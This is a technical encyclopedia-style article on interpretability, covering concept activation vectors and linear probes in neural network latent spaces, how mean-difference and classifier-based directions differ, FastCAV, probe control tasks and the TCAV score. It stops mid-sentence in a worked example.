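# Concept-based explanations with pre-defined concept directions in neural network latent spaces

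## Latent spaces, labelled concepts and probes

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that describes how a neural network works in terms of properties people can name, such as "striped", "wooden" or "has wheels". In the supervised form, an analyst chooses a property beforehand, collects examples with and without it, and feeds both to a trained network. From the network's internal activations, the analyst computes a direction that stands for the property. The analyst can then use this direction to examine whether the network represents the property and whether its outputs depend on it, for example whether a classifier's "zebra" score rises with stripes. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, but language models have much of the same geometry, and some of the ideas began in research on them.

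### Why pixel heatmaps fell short

Before concept directions, the common way to explain an image classifier's decision was a heatmap, or saliency map, which weights each pixel by its importance for the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) raised two objections to heatmaps in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced concept activation vectors. Each heatmap explains a single image, so users have to inspect many to draw a conclusion about a whole class. Users also cannot choose which concepts a heatmap tests. For example, if the ears are brighter in one cat photograph's heatmap than in another's, users still cannot tell how important ears are to the class "cat". Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to the level of abstraction, because pixel weights locate the important parts of one image,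 while people tend to reason by grouping similar examples. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could reflect the stripes, the black-and-white contrast or the texture of the fur.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from heatmaps what a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each one relied on the object or the text. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from two of these networks, made with two methods, and rated how much the object and the caption mattered. Their ratings identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment is evidence against those heatmaps,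 but it does not measure how well people would do with concept-based explanations, which the workers did not see.

### Activations and the latent space

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation for that input. Treated as a vector, the activation is a point in the layer's latent space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. This space can be very large. For example, the last block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, outputs 2,048 numbers at each of 7 × 7 image positions, or 100,352 in total. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) examined ResNet-50 layer by layer and pooled over the positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers.

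Choosing a layer cuts the model in two. Call the part up to and including that layer h, and the rest g. The whole model f is then

f(x) = g(h(x)),

where x is an input such as a photograph and h(x) is its activation. The second part, g, is the prediction head: it turns activations into outputs, here one score per class. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use this notation to bring a scattered set of methods into one scheme. The cut has a practical use. The head receives nothing about the photograph except h(x), so if stripes affect the zebra score, they do so through that vector. An analyst can also alter the vector slightly and run g on the result, without having to produce a photograph that matches. The analyst is free to choose the layer, and a finding about one layer need not hold for another.

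### What "concept" refers to

The literature uses the word "concept" for a property, for a set of examples and for a vector, sometimes within one paper.

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function c from inputs to the range from 0 to 1. For the concept "striped", c(x) might be 1 for an image of a zebra, 0 for a blank wall, and something in between for a faintly ribbed sweater. The concept is a property of the images, so it exists whether or not any network has learned to detect stripes. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier survey with a narrower definition, in which a concept must also be important for the model's decisions. Under that definition, calling stripes a concept would already imply that the classifier uses them, so the broader definition is better suited to testing whether it does.

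Nobody can write c down as a formula for stripes, so the analyst uses a set of examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and a reference set of photographs that lack the property or were picked at random. A concept specified in this way is a labelled concept. Kim and colleagues stress that the examples need not come from the model's training data and that the property need not be one of its output classes; for some of their tests they used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. However, the examples are only a sample of the property, and the sample can be skewed. If all the striped examples are shirts, they illustrate "striped shirt" just as well as "striped".

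The concept direction is the vector in latent space that represents the property. It belongs to one layer of one network, and retraining the network would generally change the vector but not the property. Having such a vector proves little on its own because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a randomly chosen set of images will also produce one.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that reads a property from activations. For "striped", a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation z and adds a constant,

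s(z) = w · z + b,

and answers "striped" if s(z) is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the answers agree as well as possible with the labels, while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Geometrically, the points where s(z) equals zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane, and w is the vector perpendicular to it. That makes w one candidate for the concept direction.

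Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the network's own classes, and noted that labels for any other factor could be used instead. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of ImageNet validation images. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step. A layer cannot add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but it can make existing information easier for a simple classifier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person on the savannah can act only on the picture.

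A successful probe needs careful interpretation. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score does not show that training put the property there. A probe may also memorise its training set when there are many activation entries and few examples, so they recommended reducing the number of entries. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports a further criticism, that the probe is separate from the model and so may detect a mere correlate of the property or something the prediction head never uses. A further test on g is needed to show that the model uses the property.

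### The assumption that concepts are directions

Representing the concept "striped" with a single vector assumes that the network arranges its activations in a suitable way. That arrangement has a weaker and a stronger form, and a probe tests only for the weaker one.

Striped examples are linearly separable from the others if some hyperplane has the striped ones on one side and the rest on the other. Stripes have a consistent direction if adding them to an image, with all else equal, moves its activation along the same vector whatever the image shows. Linear separability does not guarantee a consistent direction. In a two-dimensional example, a plain shirt has the activation (0, 0) and a striped shirt (1, 3), while a plain wall has (0, 5) and a striped wall (1, 2). A probe that checks whether the first entry exceeds 0.5 classifies all four correctly, but adding stripes moves the shirt by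 (1, 3) and the wall by (1, −3). These two vectors point in largely opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, compared with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested the stronger form on 46 image encoders. They examined changes such as "two to three" or "dry to wet" in several unrelated kinds of image, for instance dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within one kind, they paired each image showing two with the closest available image showing three, computed the difference between each pair's activations, and measured how well each difference aligned with the average of the others. They then measured how well the average from one kind of image aligned with differences in another, and compared both results with those for randomly drawn pairs.

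Within a single kind of image the alignment beat chance almost everywhere. Across kinds it often did not:

| Change | Within one kind of image | Across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| two → three | 100% | 46.9% |
| dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| ancient → modern | 100% | 81.7% |

The percentages are the shares of cases, across all the models, in which the alignment was distinguishable from chance. This is a weak criterion, since a cosine of 0.1 can meet it. In a transformer trained on class labels, the two-to-three direction had cosines of about 0.5 within each kind of image and almost zero between kinds. In SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the cosines were 0.65 to 0.86 within kinds and 0.17 to 0.54 between them. Encoders with stronger directions within each kind of image also tended to have directions that were more similar between kinds. A stripe direction computed from fabrics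 may therefore not match the one for zebras, and the only way to find out is to test it on images of zebras.

In language models, the same assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also rejects the strong version for transformers, now the standard type of language model, but adds that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range. One reason to expect such directions is that much of a network's computation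 between layers is weighted summing, which causes little distortion in features laid out along straight lines.

The weak version is so loose that it is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim becomes definite only when it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Their example is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" scored 62 to 75%, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" scored 99%. The network encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was, so the analyst's first choice of concept, piece colour, did not match the encoding.

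### From word vectors to concept activation vectors

The idea that directions can carry meaning became widely known through word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a roughly constant offset marks a relation such as male to female, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Their vectors answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions. Later results were mixed. GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one, according to the survey of the linear representation hypothesis. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, concluded that the standard test was flawed but that several embeddings do contain such regularities. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman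 is to Homemaker?* (2016) had already applied this geometry to a named concept, gender. It identified a gender subspace and proposed shifting neutral words such as "nurse" until they were equally far from "he" and "she".

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) were the first to systematically match human concepts to the internals of image models. Their paper, *Network Dissection*, looked at single units. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with hundreds of objects and scenes as well as parts, materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. For each unit of a convolutional layer, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above it. They then compared these regions with the annotated regions for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. A unit counted as a detector for a concept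 if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that the ranking of networks stayed stable when they changed it.

They also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They randomly rotated the latent space formed by 256 units of a scene classifier, so that each new axis mixed many of the old units. A prediction head that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same outputs as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This suggests that random directions seldom line up with nameable concepts. The experiment did not test whether a deliberately chosen mixture of units could represent a concept better than the best single unit. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec found that it could.

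Kim and colleagues took the same step in a 2017 preprint, published in 2018. They let the user supply the examples instead of using a fixed collection of annotations, and they looked for a direction anywhere in the latent space. They also added a score, TCAV, that measures how a class's output responds to small steps along that direction.

### Starting from labels or from the latent space

Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from one vector space to another. The model's space, E_m, has axes such as pixel values and activations, while the axes of the human space, E_h, are concepts. A probe for "striped" supplies one coordinate in E_h. They say that the function "need not be perfect". It may leave aspects of the model's space unexplained, and it will unavoidably miss some human concepts. A dozen probes, for example, give only a dozen coordinates and leave anything else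 in the activation unexplained.

With labelled concepts, the analyst starts with a word and examples, and looks for its counterpart in the network. In concept discovery, an algorithm searches the latent space for recurring patterns without using concept labels, and people inspect and name the patterns afterwards. An early example is ACE (2019), which cuts images into segments and groups those whose activations lie close together. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) uses this difference in supervision as one of the main ways to classify methods in the field.

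Concept-based methods also differ in when they introduce concepts. TCAV and ACE explain a network after training and leave it unchanged. Other models build concepts into their architecture. Concept bottleneck models, for example, make predictions through units trained to match labelled concepts. Some of these models instead discover their concepts during training, such as ProtoPNet, which learns prototype vectors and scores new images by their similarity to them.

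A labelled concept has a meaning before the analysis begins, so researchers can use it to test a specific suspicion, but the analysis covers only the concepts on the list of labels. Bau and colleagues warned that their own method will give a low score to a unit that matches an understandable concept if that concept is missing from the Broden dataset. Concept discovery is not restricted to a list, but, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues observe, what it finds may make no sense to a person, and somebody still has to label it afterwards.

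## Computing a direction from labelled examples

To turn labelled examples into a concept direction, an analyst chooses a layer, a reference set and a rule for fitting the vector. Most methods use one of two rules. The first is to train a linear classifier to separate the concept's examples from the reference set and use the classifier's weight vector, called the separating normal. The second is to subtract the reference set's average activation from the concept examples' average activation, which gives the mean difference. The two vectors can point in clearly different directions even when they come from the same examples, and they suit different tasks.

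### From examples to activations

In the method of Kim and colleagues, the analyst runs the striped examples and a reference set of random photographs through the network and records one activation per photograph at the chosen layer. If the layer is convolutional, the analyst flattens the activations at all image positions into a single vector. The analyst then labels each activation zᵢ with tᵢ = +1 for a striped example or tᵢ = −1 for a reference example, and fits a direction to the labelled vectors without using the network again.

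The best layer depends on the concept. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and computed directions for texture concepts after every pass through the training data. At the end of each of the network's four blocks, they measured how accurately each direction separated its texture from random images, and ranked the textures by that accuracy over all of training. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" ranked near the top in all four. An analyst who looks only at the last block could conclude that the network had hardly learned "wave".

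### The separating normal

The classifier is a linear probe with the score s(z) = w · z + b. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average loss over all n examples plus a penalty on long weight vectors:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(tᵢ, s(zᵢ)) + λ‖w‖².

The usual classifiers differ in the loss ℓ:

| Classifier | Loss for one example | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | max(0, 1 − t·s) | Ignores examples well inside the correct side |
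| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−t·s)) | Treats the score as the log-odds of the concept |
| Ridge regression | (t − s)² | Pulls every score towards +1 or −1 |

The penalty strongly affects the result because, with 60 striped and 60 random photographs in a space of 100,352 dimensions, countless hyperplanes will normally separate the two sets perfectly. The resulting w depends on the loss, on λ, and sometimes on chance. For example, the original TCAV software trains an SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w in small steps, taking the examples in random order. Two runs on the same photographs can therefore give different vectors.

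### The mean difference

If z̄₊ is the average activation of the concept's examples and z̄₋ the average of the reference set, the mean difference is

v = z̄₊ − z̄₋.

The same vector also comes out of a regression that reverses the roles of label and activation. A classifier predicts the label from the activation. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, instead predict the activation from the label, using the model z ≈ t·v + b, in which b is now a vector. The least-squares solution is

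v = cov(z, t) / var(t).

Each entry of v is the covariance of that entry of the activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. If the labels are 0 and 1 and a share p of the examples has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(z̄₊ − z̄₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so v is the difference between the averages, z̄₊ − z̄₋. With labels of −1 and +1, v is half as long but points the same way. The covariance formula also works with graded labels, such as how strongly striped an object is.

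The formula and its use for concepts both predate 2025. Pahde and colleagues take the argument from Haufe and colleagues, who made it in 2014 about linear models of brain recordings. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) trace the use of the mean difference as a concept activation vector to a 2019 dissertation.

A few wrong labels also have little effect on the direction of the mean difference. A random reference set will usually contain some striped objects. If they make up a share q of the set and resemble the other striped examples, the mean difference shrinks to 1 − q times its length, but its direction stays the same. Pahde and colleagues tested the opposite mistake by adding increasing numbers of images without the concept to the concept's examples. The separating normals quickly moved away from the true direction, while the mean difference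 stayed close to it.

### A numerical example

A small example shows why the rules disagree. Suppose a layer's activations have only three coordinates and half of the images are striped:

z₁ = t + n₁, z₂ = n₂, z₃ = n₃.

The label t is +1 for striped images and −1 for the rest. The three noise terms average zero and do not depend on t. The terms n₁ and n₂ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The term n₃ is independent of both and has variance 6. For example, n₁ and n₂ could mostly reflect the photograph's contrast, which raises both coordinates whether or not there are stripes, and z₃ could reflect the object's size.

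The average activation is (1, 0, 0) for striped images and (−1, 0, 0) for the others. The mean difference is (2, 0, 0), which points along (1, 0, 0). Adding stripes to an image without changing anything else shifts the activation by the same vector, since t goes from −1 to +1 while z₂ and z₃ stay the same.

A classifier has a different aim, which is to make as few mistakes as possible. If it used z₁ alone, its score would be t + n₁, with a noise variance of 1. It can do better because z₂ contains no information about stripes but a lot about n₁. Subtracting 0.8 z₂ gives the score

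z₁ − 0.8 z₂ = t + (n₁ − 0.8 n₂),

whose noise has variance 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The signal is as strong as before, and the standard deviation of the noise has fallen from 1 to 0.6. If the noise is normally distributed, the error rate drops from about 16% to about 5%. Take an unstriped photograph with high contrast, where n₁ = 1.5 and n₂ = 1.6. Its z₁ is 0.5, so a classifier that used only z₁ would call it striped. The corrected score is 0.5 − 1.28 = −0.78, which gives the right answer.

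The best separating normal therefore points along (1, −0.8, 0), at an angle of about 39° to the mean difference (cosine 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78). Although z₃ varies more than the other coordinates, its component is zero in both vectors because it is unrelated to the stripes and to the noise in z₁.

The general formula for the best normal is Fisher's linear discriminant,

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(z̄₊ − z̄₋),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the mean difference away from directions in which the noise is large. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that the tilt disappears if the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every coordinate. For two coordinates like z₁ and z₂, Pahde and colleagues prove that the noise in the score is smallest when the second weight is minus the covariance of the noise terms divided by the variance of the second, here −0.8/1.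 They also prove that, for the same average scores, logistic regression expects a better fit from the less noisy weight vector, and they give a similar result for SVMs on perfectly separable data.

The angle between the two vectors also depends on the units of the coordinates. If the network represents z₁ on a scale ten times larger, the mean difference becomes (20, 0, 0) and still points along the first axis. A tenth of the old weight on z₁ now gives the same score, so the classifier's normal becomes (0.1, −0.8, 0), and its cosine with the mean difference falls to 0.12. Pahde and colleagues show that, in logistic regression without a penalty, the weight shrinks in this way as the coordinate's scale grows. They found that rescaling the activations before fitting brought classifier normals closer to the true direction, but that researchers often skip this step.

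### Reading a concept and describing its effect

The separating normal is the right vector for deciding whether an image contains the concept, and in the example it gives a third as many errors as the mean difference. However, it doesn't correctly describe how stripes change an activation. Moving along (1, −0.8, 0) raises z₁ and lowers z₂, whereas stripes leave z₂ unchanged. If the prediction head uses z₂, lowering z₂ will also change its output, and an analyst could mistake that change for an effect of stripes. The same error can distort TCAV scores.

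Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, conclude that each concept needs a pair of directions. They write the activation at one image position as

z = α·s + β·d,

where s is the direction in which the network writes the concept, α is how much of the concept is present, and d is a distractor, a direction of variation that has nothing to do with the concept. To recover α, a weight vector w must satisfy w · d = 0 and w · s = 1. The first condition means that w depends on the distractor as well as on the concept. If s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), for instance, w has to be (1, −1), and its cosine with s is only 0.71. In their account, the reading direction w shows where in an image the concept is present, while a step along the writing direction s shows how the prediction responds to more of it.

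Pahde and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending the mean difference for measuring a model's sensitivity to a concept and for removing an unwanted concept from a model. They expect separating normals to do better for concept bottleneck models built on top of a trained network, because these models need accurate concept scores, and the classifier that uses the scores can compensate for a tilted direction. The mean difference cancels only variation that is unrelated to the label. If most of the striped examples but few of the others were photographed outdoors, the direction will also encode being outdoors.

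### Testing the directions with inserted artefacts

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a real network, so Pahde and colleagues added concepts to images. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which networks had to sort into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one group. They also used FunnyBirds, a tool for drawing artificial birds, to generate a dataset of ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak, with all other parts random. Networks trained on these images can learn the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut, and they have to use the defining part to classify the birds.

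The team could then compute each test image's activation with and without the concept and treat the difference as the true direction. They compared this direction with the mean difference and with the normals from SVMs and lasso, logistic and ridge regression. The networks came from the VGG, ResNet, ReXNet, EfficientNet and Vision Transformer families.

The mean difference had a higher cosine with the true direction than the SVM's normal did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The SVM's normal was more accurate at separating images with the concept from those without it. Results for the other convolutional networks followed the same pattern. The cosine comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, since the "true direction" is itself a difference between activations. But the mean difference comes from unpaired images that differ in many other ways, so it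 was not guaranteed to be close to the paired differences.

In a more practical test, the team checked whether a better direction helps to remove a shortcut. They fine-tuned each network with an extra loss term, (∇g(z) · v)², where ∇g(z) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activation. The term is large when a small step along v changes the output, so training discourages the network from relying on v. They then inserted the artefact into every test image and measured accuracy. A network that still used the shortcut would make many errors.

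| Network | Artefact | No correction | SVM normal | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG16 | timestamp | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| ResNet50 | timestamp | 51% | 68% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | timestamp | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | brightness | 38% | 48% | 61% |
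| Vision Transformer | timestamp | 67% | 61% | 73% |

The mean difference matched or beat the SVM in every row, but by varying amounts. The gain was largest for the timestamp in VGG16, where the mean difference reduced the share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp region from 62% to 26%, while the SVM reduced it only to 55%. In the same network, correcting for brightness with the SVM's normal lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78% to 69%, while the mean difference left it at 78%. In the Vision Transformer, much of the gap was due to the choice of classifier, since logistic regression reached 62% and 72%, almost the same as the mean difference. For band-aids, which occur naturally in the skin-lesion images, the choice of direction made little difference. VGG16 rose from 75% to 78% with the SVM and 79% with the mean difference, and the other networks had hardly relied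 on band-aids before correction.

In an earlier version of the same study, Pahde and colleagues corrected a ResNet18 for brightness, and the mean difference did worse than logistic regression, with 67% accuracy against 74%. For the timestamp, the mean difference gave the best accuracy on altered images, 73%, but accuracy on unaltered ones dropped from 84% to 76%. A direction closer to the true one therefore usually helps with this kind of correction but does not guarantee the best result.

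### FastCAV

The mean difference also takes much less computation. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, averages all activations, subtracts this overall average from the average of the concept's examples, and scales the result to length 1. The overall average lies on the line between the two group averages, so the result always has the same direction as the mean difference. FastCAV's computation grows with the number of examples times the number of dimensions. An SVM trained by stochastic gradient descent repeats a calculation of that size many times.

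Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with such an SVM on eight image classifiers, using 60 images per concept and 60 random images. FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster, and at most 63.6 times. In the layer just before ResNet-50's output, FastCAV took 0.3 seconds per direction and the SVM took 13.8. For RegNetY, whose layers have nearly 1.9 million dimensions on average, the full set of SVM runs did not finish within four days. Speed matters because a single TCAV analysis can require hundreds of directions. The study of textures during training used 100 reference sets per concept in four blocks after every pass through the data, which would have been impractical with SVMs.

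FastCAV lost no accuracy in exchange. On new images, averaged over layers, it distinguished concept images from random ones with 82 to 95% accuracy, and it beat the SVM in six of the seven models for which both produced results. This seems to contradict the numerical example, where the separating normal made far fewer errors. The likely reason is the small number of training images. The classifier in the numerical example used the exact correlations between the noise terms. A real one has to estimate them in hundreds of thousands of dimensions from 120 images, and using that estimate can lower accuracy instead of raising it. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the full Fisher discriminant, it scored 72% on ResNet-50, against 89% for FastCAV, but 89% on one Vision Transformer, against 83%. With a few dozen examples per concept, a separating normal will not reliably detect the concept better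 than FastCAV's direction.

The average cosine similarity between the FastCAV and SVM directions was 0.81 to 0.90 across the models, and 0.68 to 0.89 in the layer before the output. The two methods also ranked concepts similarly in a TCAV analysis of the class "ladybug". FastCAV is therefore a reasonable replacement for an SVM, but it is unclear which method comes closer to the true direction, because the true direction was not known in this study.

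### Relative directions

The reference set can also consist of examples of other concepts. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar directions when the analyst computes each against random images, because both directions also contain whatever distinguishes hair from everything else. For finer distinctions, they proposed relative CAVs, where the analyst trains the classifier to separate examples of concept C from examples of concept D. The projection of an activation onto the resulting vector shows which of the two it resembles more. With three or more concepts, the reference set for each contains examples of all the others, so the reference set for "striped" might be a mixture of "dotted" and "meshed" images.

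A relative direction has a narrower meaning than an ordinary one. For example, a photograph of a bald man still gets a score on the axis from black to brown hair, and the score does not show that he has neither. The reference set is therefore part of the direction's definition, and an analyst who reports a result for "striped" also needs to state what the striped examples were compared with.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, builds relative directions from the border between two concepts. The method picks pairs of activations, one from each concept, that face each other across the border. It scales each pair's difference to length 1 and finds the vector most similar to all these differences. Walker tested it on a small network for handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. In almost all cases, a small step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more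 than a step along the ordinary relative CAV. The boundary vectors also added up better: the vector between digits 1 and 2 plus the one between 2 and 3 more often came closest to the one between 1 and 3. The main tests used a single 64-dimensional layer, so the results may not carry over to large networks.

### Directions from prompts

In a language model, the examples are texts, and the latent space contains one activation for every token, a word or piece of a word. The analyst therefore chooses a layer and then either picks a token position, often the last in the prompt, or averages the activations over all tokens. The rules for computing the direction stay the same. In one experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau defined concepts for a film review classifier using hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives, and fitted linear classifiers to the activations.

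With models that generate text, a common approach is to write prompts in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. For politeness, a pair could be "Could you please close the window?" and "Close the window." The analyst subtracts the second activation from the first in each pair and averages over the pairs:

v = (1/m) Σⱼ (zⱼ₊ − zⱼ₋).

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is again the mean difference. Pairing helps because the shared content, here the window, largely cancels within each pair. Pahde and colleagues had to manipulate images to get comparable pairs, whereas in text a small edit is often enough. But the edit can change other things too. The polite sentence above is also longer and is a question, and if every polite prompt is like this, the direction will include length and question form. Researchers often add such a vector to the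 activations while the model generates text to make the property stronger, and then call it a steering vector.

### How many examples to use

Different users of the same method will draw different random images and get different directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this variation by keeping the concept's images fixed and drawing 30 random reference sets. The average cosine similarity between two directions for the same concept was 0.60 to 0.83 with FastCAV, depending on the model, and 0.22 to 0.45 with the SVM. In FastCAV, only the average of the random images changes between runs, while the SVM learns a new boundary each time and its training is also random.

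Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how this variation, measured as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries, depends on the number N of reference examples. For logistic regression with a fixed set of concept examples, they proved that, under some technical conditions, this total variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N as N becomes large. Ten times as many reference examples then reduce the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. They derived similar behaviour for SVMs and the mean difference, but did not test the mean difference in experiments.

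Their experiments with images, census records and film reviews broadly agreed with the 1/N rule, though images were a partial exception. With logistic regression on ResNet-50, the variance first rose and began to fall only after about 200 random reference images, for reasons they don't explain. Increasing the number from 20 to 100 may therefore not make such a direction any more stable.

The rule covers only the part of the error that comes from the reference set. For the mean difference in the numerical example, it is easy to calculate both parts. With n striped and N unstriped images, the variance of the error in each coordinate is the coordinate's noise variance times (1/n + 1/N). Errors in z₂ and z₃, with variances 1 and 6, turn the vector away from (1, 0, 0):

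| Striped images | Unstriped images | Typical angle to the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 13.6° |
| 60 | 600 | 10.2° |
| 60 | unlimited | 9.7° |
| 120 | 120 | 9.7° |

Adding sixty images of each kind helps as much as adding an unlimited number of unstriped ones. In a real layer, the errors add up over thousands of coordinates, which helps explain why the cosines between directions from repeated runs are so far below 1.

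In practice, reference images take almost no effort to collect, unlike concept images, so it makes sense to choose the size of the concept set first. Kim and colleagues got usable directions from 30 images per concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60, because FastCAV's accuracy stayed high with more than 60 images in the three networks they checked. When an analyst needs the vector itself, for instance to remove a shortcut or steer a model, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a single fit with as many reference examples as possible. For a TCAV score, they recommend averaging several runs, each with a modest number of reference examples.

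## Testing whether a model uses a concept

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a network's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the concept, an analyst must check whether the output of the prediction head g changes when the activation moves along the concept's direction.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

Even the claim that a concept is readable needs a check, because a flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The random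 tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so most of its accuracy on the real tags could have come from memorising words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26).

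The control task assumes that the activations do not contain the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The objection is reasonable because each random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually contain the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

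*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning succeed when patched into another run. As a control task, it trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position in the reasoning. All 50 real probes had a higher area under the ROC curve (AUROC) than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

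A selective probe can still detect a property that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the encoders for tense on other sentences. For one of the encoders, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When that encoder was instead trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, the probe was 82.9% accurate.

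Much of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which were ready-made. When the same type of encoder started from random word vectors, the tense probe's accuracy was only 61%. The experiment shows that a network can encode a property that its task does not require. The team did not alter the activations and observe the outputs, so the experiment does not show that the encoder's outputs are unaffected by tense.

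### From a derivative to the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues bring in the prediction head through a derivative. Let g_k(z) be the score for class k, such as "zebra", before the network converts its scores to probabilities, and let v be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. A small step ε along v changes entry i of the activation by εvᵢ. This changes the class score by about εvᵢ times the score's rate of change with respect to that entry. Adding up these contributions and dividing by ε gives the sensitivity of class k to the concept for the image x:

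S(x) = lim (ε→0) [g_k(z + εv) − g_k(z)] / ε = ∇g_k(z) · v.

The gradient ∇g_k(z) lists the rates of change for all entries. A positive S(x) means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

TCAV = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k).

If stripes have a TCAV score of 0.9 for zebras, a small step along the stripe direction raises the zebra score in 90% of zebra images.

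The result depends on the direction. In the numerical example, suppose the head computes the class score with weights (1, 2, 2):

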